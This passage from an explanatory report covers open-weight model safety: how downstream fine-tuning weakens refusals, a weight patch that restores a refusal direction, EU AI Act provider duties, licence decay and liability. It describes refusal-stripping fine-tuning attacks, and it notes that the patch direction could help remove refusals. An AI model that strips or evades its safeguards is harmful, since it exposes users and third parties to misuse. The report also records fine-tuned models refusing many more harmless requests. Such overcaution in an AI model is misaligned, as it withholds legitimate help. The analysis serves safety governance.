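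More direct evidence comes from Hugging Face, where Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 models that other people had derived from four small open-weight models. They had a language model check the model cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety. Only 147 of the derived models, about 5%, had a card that documented anything about safety. Among models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, 324 of 3,353 did, or about 10%. These figures overstate the precautions taken, because some developers used the safety notes to say that they had removed the model's refusals. On the other hand, many of the models may be private experiments that nobody puts into a product, and developers may test a model without publishing the results.

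The researchers also tested some of the derived models. On harmful requests, seven fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B scored about 3 points below the aligned original on average, ranging from 14 points worse to 6 points better. The worst had been trained on a content-safety dataset and had a safety note on its model card, while the best had no safety note. Four versions of Qwen3 1.7B showed no average loss of safety but refused 20 percentage points more harmless requests. The researchers chose the models by hand and included some that were deliberately unsafe, so the averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. Still, the results give developers good reason to test any fine-tuned model from a stranger, regardless of what is on its model card.

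### Is it fair to ask this of small firms?

The health assistant needed clinicians, Swahili speakers, 2,400 test prompts and at least one expensive chip. Many small firms have none of these. Goh and colleagues describe tests done by a government agency with its own safety staff. They concede that testing by builders may shift the burden away from the companies that train the most advanced models, but they intend it to add to those companies' tests, not replace them. CFG likewise gives the developers of open-weight models the main responsibility for building in safeguards.

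The usual answer is that only the builder knows the context, which is also an argument for lightly aligned releases. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* is cited in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 experts on open models.

This reply justifies leaving the builder to write the content policy, find representative data and decide when a person should take over, but it does not justify vague model cards. An upstream developer can publish its safety results for each language, state which filters were on during testing and notify registered users of a fix without knowing anything about the clinic. If it does not, thousands of builders must each do the work themselves or go without it.

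Shared tools can reduce the burden further. The Singapore agency is building one platform for safety tests and another for filters, so that its product teams don't each have to start from nothing. Han and Takahashi propose a patch that someone could make once for a whole family of fine-tuned models. They find the direction *v* in the aligned original's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then change certain weight matrices *W* in each derived model:

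*W* ← *W* + *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The patch strengthens the part of the matrix's output that lies along *v* by a factor of 1 + *λ*, usually 1.2 for the small models. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one older chip. The patch raised the Llama family's safety score by 8.5 points on average with few side effects, but the Qwen family showed a sharper trade-off between safety, wrongful refusals and general ability. The researchers did not test the patch against optimised jailbreaks, and publishing the direction could also help someone remove refusals.

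A developer who still can't do the remaining work can offer a narrower product, as the clinic's firm did in Swahili. That protects patients from bad answers, but people who speak languages with little training data then get less from the model, even when its weights are free.

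## Who is answerable in law and under the licence?

In the European Union, the company that publishes an open-weight model must account for its training data and, if the model is powerful enough, assess its risks. A firm that fine-tunes the model almost never takes over those duties, though it remains responsible for the product it builds. Separate rules govern compensation for harm, and the EU's new ones apply only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Licences can forbid dangerous uses, but the restrictions often disappear from the public record after one or two rounds of modification.

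### EU duties for model developers

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on "providers" of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. If Alibaba uploads a model to Hugging Face, the provider is Alibaba, not Hugging Face. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and generates either language or images or video from text. A billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data typically reaches that threshold.

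| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
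| Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the articles that contain these duties. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still has the open-source exemption and its limits.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B passed that threshold in 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, and a provider can argue that its model is not among the most capable. These rules apply equally to models released under an open licence. The cybersecurity duty suits open models poorly because it is partly meant to prevent the theft of weights, which the developer of an open model plans to publish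 anyway.

Open-source developers must still publish the data summary because, as the Commission points out, releasing weights reveals little about the training data. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information they are exempt from giving builders includes where the training data came from and how they curated it, which the clinic's firm would want to know. They instead have to publish only the model's architecture and how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. The firm may therefore have a stronger legal claim to details about data preparation from the provider of a closed model than from the provider of an open one.

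### Which releases count as open source

A developer who publishes a model's weights qualifies for the exemption only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research, or that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires such permission above 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading Llama does not qualify.

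A developer may still forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly single out groups. It may also sell optional support. It loses the exemption if people can get the model only through its own paid website, or if it collects their personal data for any purpose other than security.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

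Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. CFG notes that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The French developer Mistral has reportedly committed to it. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

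A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. It has to show compliance some other way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. Signing may reduce any later fine. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to make a code valid across the EU, so the code remains a way of proving compliance.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to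 comply, and need not retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionately hard. Downstream firms can file complaints against a provider, so the clinic's firm has some recourse if it never receives the required documentation.

On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such a measure could end access to a hosted model within hours, but once weights are published, it could only stop the developer from distributing more copies in the EU.

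### When a modifier becomes a provider

Fine-tuning produces a different model, so the European Commission had to decide when the fine-tuner should count as its provider. A modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

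Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Suppose the clinic's firm takes a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes all the weights on 1 billion tokens:

original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³

fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹

The firm's fine-tuning is below the threshold by a factor of 5,000. To reach it, the firm would have to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens, one third of the number used to pretrain the model.

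If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The lower substitute is about 3.3 × 10²², still almost 700 times the compute the firm used.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

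A firm can also become a provider without training anything. A developer might release a model abroad and clearly exclude its use in the EU. If the clinic's firm builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider.

### Is computing power a good measure?

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about one six-hundredth of the tokens needed to meet the one-third rule for that model, and Betley and colleagues needed only a few thousand examples to cause emergent misalignment. But a university that trained a model on trillions of tokens of harmless Swedish text could meet the rule.

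The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" and expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. It chose computing power because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and set the threshold relative to the original model so that the rule treats small and large models alike. A test of behaviour would be harder to apply, because the effect of the same fine-tuning varies with the random seed, and whether a firm became a provider might therefore depend on chance.

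Provider status would also do little to prevent misuse, which makes the rule more sensible. Someone who strips a model's refusals in order to misuse it will not be deterred by a duty to summarise the training data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission justifies the threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large modifications. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller ones, including the removal of refusals, and should allow for them before release, as OpenAI did when it attacked gpt-oss. Below the systemic-risk level, however, these rules require neither the original provider nor the fine-tuner to assess what happens when the refusals are removed.

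The guidelines call the threshold indicative, while the Commission's FAQ describes it as the specific point at which a modifier becomes a provider. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide that someone whose modification falls below the threshold but has dangerous effects is also a provider.

### Refusal training enters the law

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The European Parliament and Council list possible precautions both in the model itself, such as data cleaning and refusal training, and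 around it, such as filters.

For open-source releases, it is unclear what counts as a significant modification. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals seems significant because it changes the weights, but it can take very little data and money. A developer whose model refuses such requests has a good defence if regulators judge significance by the technical change, but would need a more durable safeguard, such as removing the relevant images before training, if they judge it by the effort involved. However, the regulation requires only that corrective measures be reasonable for the particular system, considering how the provider released it.

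The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. They require a company that makes such a system, for example software for robot-assisted surgery, to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical help it needs. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly sign agreements with the thousands of people who download it, so makers of high-risk products may prefer models whose developers offer contracts.

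### The United States and China

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict their release, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open releases.

The federal government can use its power over closed models more easily than over open-weight ones, because a developer can disable a closed model but not weights it has already published. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality.

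California has gone further than the federal government. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any fine-tuning they do. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not cover the clinic's firm, which used 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one two-millionth of the threshold.

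Another California law, AB 316, is more relevant to small firms. If someone sues over harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used it cannot argue in defence that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a service to the public in China. A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights is therefore responsible for the chatbot's output, even though another company trained the model. Guidance for open-source developers is softer. TC260, the standards committee behind version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2026), wants developers and open-source communities to work more closely together. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends stronger rules on disclosing risks,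 clearly defined prohibited uses and clearer security obligations. Webster pointed out in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), that open releases have continued, although observers have predicted since early 2025 that the government would eventually force developers to keep their models closed.

### What licences forbid

A developer can use a licence to restrict what others do with its model. Llama's is the best-known restrictive licence for open weights. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that allow almost anything.

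| | Llama licence | Apache 2.0 or MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A long list, including weapons, malware and unlicensed medical practice | None |
| Very large companies | Need separate permission | Same terms as everyone else |
| What a product must carry | A copy of the licence and the words "Built with Llama" | The licence text and copyright notice |
| Companies based in the EU | No rights to the multimodal models | Same terms as everyone else |

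Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* probably allows an assistant that explains illnesses, but one that diagnoses patients might count as practising medicine without a licence. The policy would also require the clinic's firm to have the proper consents to process health information and to tell users about any known dangers. These would include the failures the firm found in Swahili if it launched that version anyway.

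Some of the terms have odd results. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a power company may not use Llama to run a city's electricity grid, even if a government has certified the company to do so. A firm in Lisbon has no right to fine-tune a multimodal Llama model, but an American firm may build a product on the same model and sell it in Lisbon.

Honest builders can learn the limits from such terms, which also give the developer grounds to act against those who ignore them. The terms are unlikely to deter someone who plans to write malware, and the developer can act only if it finds out about a violation. Meta relies on other people to report violations.

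OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that this licence, together with the open weights, settled the question of government use in advance, because an agency can run the models on an isolated classified network with "no usage policy to negotiate". Everyone else has the same freedom, so nearly all of the protection against misuse has to come from safeguards built into the weights and from the law.

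### Do the restrictions survive copying?

When someone fine-tunes a model, its abilities mostly carry over automatically, but its licence terms reach the next user only if the fine-tuner restates them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often that happens. Using records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face, collected in October 2025, they found about a million links between models and the models they came from. They then checked the licences of 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses. The descendants were up to ten steps away from the originals, and a step could be fine-tuning, merging two models, or compressing one.

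The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, a share of 100% would fall to 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The decline was broadly similar for models descended from Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell which terms apply to a model from its licence and those of its ancestors. An outsider could do so for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some greater depths, but fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They define the "governance horizon" as the depth at which fewer than a fifth of models can still be checked, which was seven steps. The problem was usually a missing licence, though conflicting or unclear licences became more common at greater depths.

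Merging models adds a smaller problem. When a merged model had both restricted and unrestricted parents, its maker put it under a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. Older models may differ in other ways that explain part of this gap.

The obligations still apply after seven steps, so a builder can be bound by a restriction that no longer appears anywhere on the model's page. Even permissive licences get lost. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites a February 2026 audit in which 95.8% of Hugging Face models with a permissive label lacked the licence text that the licence itself requires. A firm that downloads one of these models may be unable to prove that it has permission to use it.

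Licence restrictions persist better in software packages. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive the licences were among packages that depend on strictly licensed ones in PyPI, the main library of Python code. The average score fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps of dependency, then largely levelled off. They attribute this to the explicit, machine-readable links between packages. The comparison is loose because the packages' licences require sharing code openly rather than avoiding harmful uses, and the two measures differ.

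Hugging Face could improve matters, but the effect would depend on which rule it adopted. In simulations, making unlabelled models inherit their ancestors' terms did nothing until the platform enforced the rule on more than half of them, because many family lines contain no stated terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare its terms, with "restricted" as the default, worked at lower enforcement rates. At 75% enforcement, this requirement moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, though individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

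For now, a downstream developer has to find out which earlier models theirs is based on and read each one's licence. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, advises companies to confirm that the licence allows fine-tuning, redistribution and the intended product, since terms for internal use may differ from those for customer-facing products. It adds that courts are still deciding how copyright applies to generative AI.

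### When a modified model causes harm

Suppose the clinic's firm releases its Swahili assistant too early, and a patient is injured after following its advice. A licence cannot settle the patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to it. Being far below the one-third threshold does not help the firm either, because the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act and do not cover liability.

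The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient's most obvious claim is against the firm, as the maker of the assistant.

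Whether the upstream developer is also liable depends partly on why it published the model. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that shares a model for research should be covered by this exclusion. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case, and no court has yet interpreted the new exclusion.

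The directive also makes anyone who substantially modifies a product, outside the original maker's control, liable as its manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. That defence works for a car with new seats and faulty brakes, but hardly works for a fine-tuned model, in which any weight may have changed. The firm's best evidence would be test results from before and after fine-tuning. In the earlier example, those results would both help and hurt the firm, because medical errors became rarer but the assistant answered more harmful requests.

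*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models proportionately responsible for foreseeable harms. Under such a rule, a developer could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable that fine-tuning would weaken its model's refusals, because researchers have documented the effect since 2023. It could argue that it warned builders to test again, and that only the builder knew, for example, that the model would advise patients in Swahili. A more specific warning in the model card would strengthen that argument.

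American courts have begun to consider how far responsibility extends up the supply chain, though in a case about a hosted chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son, a heavy user of the company's chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her proceed with claims that the app was a defective product, and with claims against Google as the supplier of a component. The complaint alleged that Google had played a substantial part in building its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on who was responsible.

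A company that publishes weights and has no contact with the people who use them is much less involved than Google allegedly was. That may protect the company from liability, but it may also leave some victims with no one to sue. If an anonymous hobbyist removes a model's refusals and republishes it for free, and a stranger then uses it to hurt someone, the hobbyist may be impossible to find and the stranger unable to pay. The upstream developer would then be the only party with money, and its defence would be that two other people had to act before its model caused any harm.
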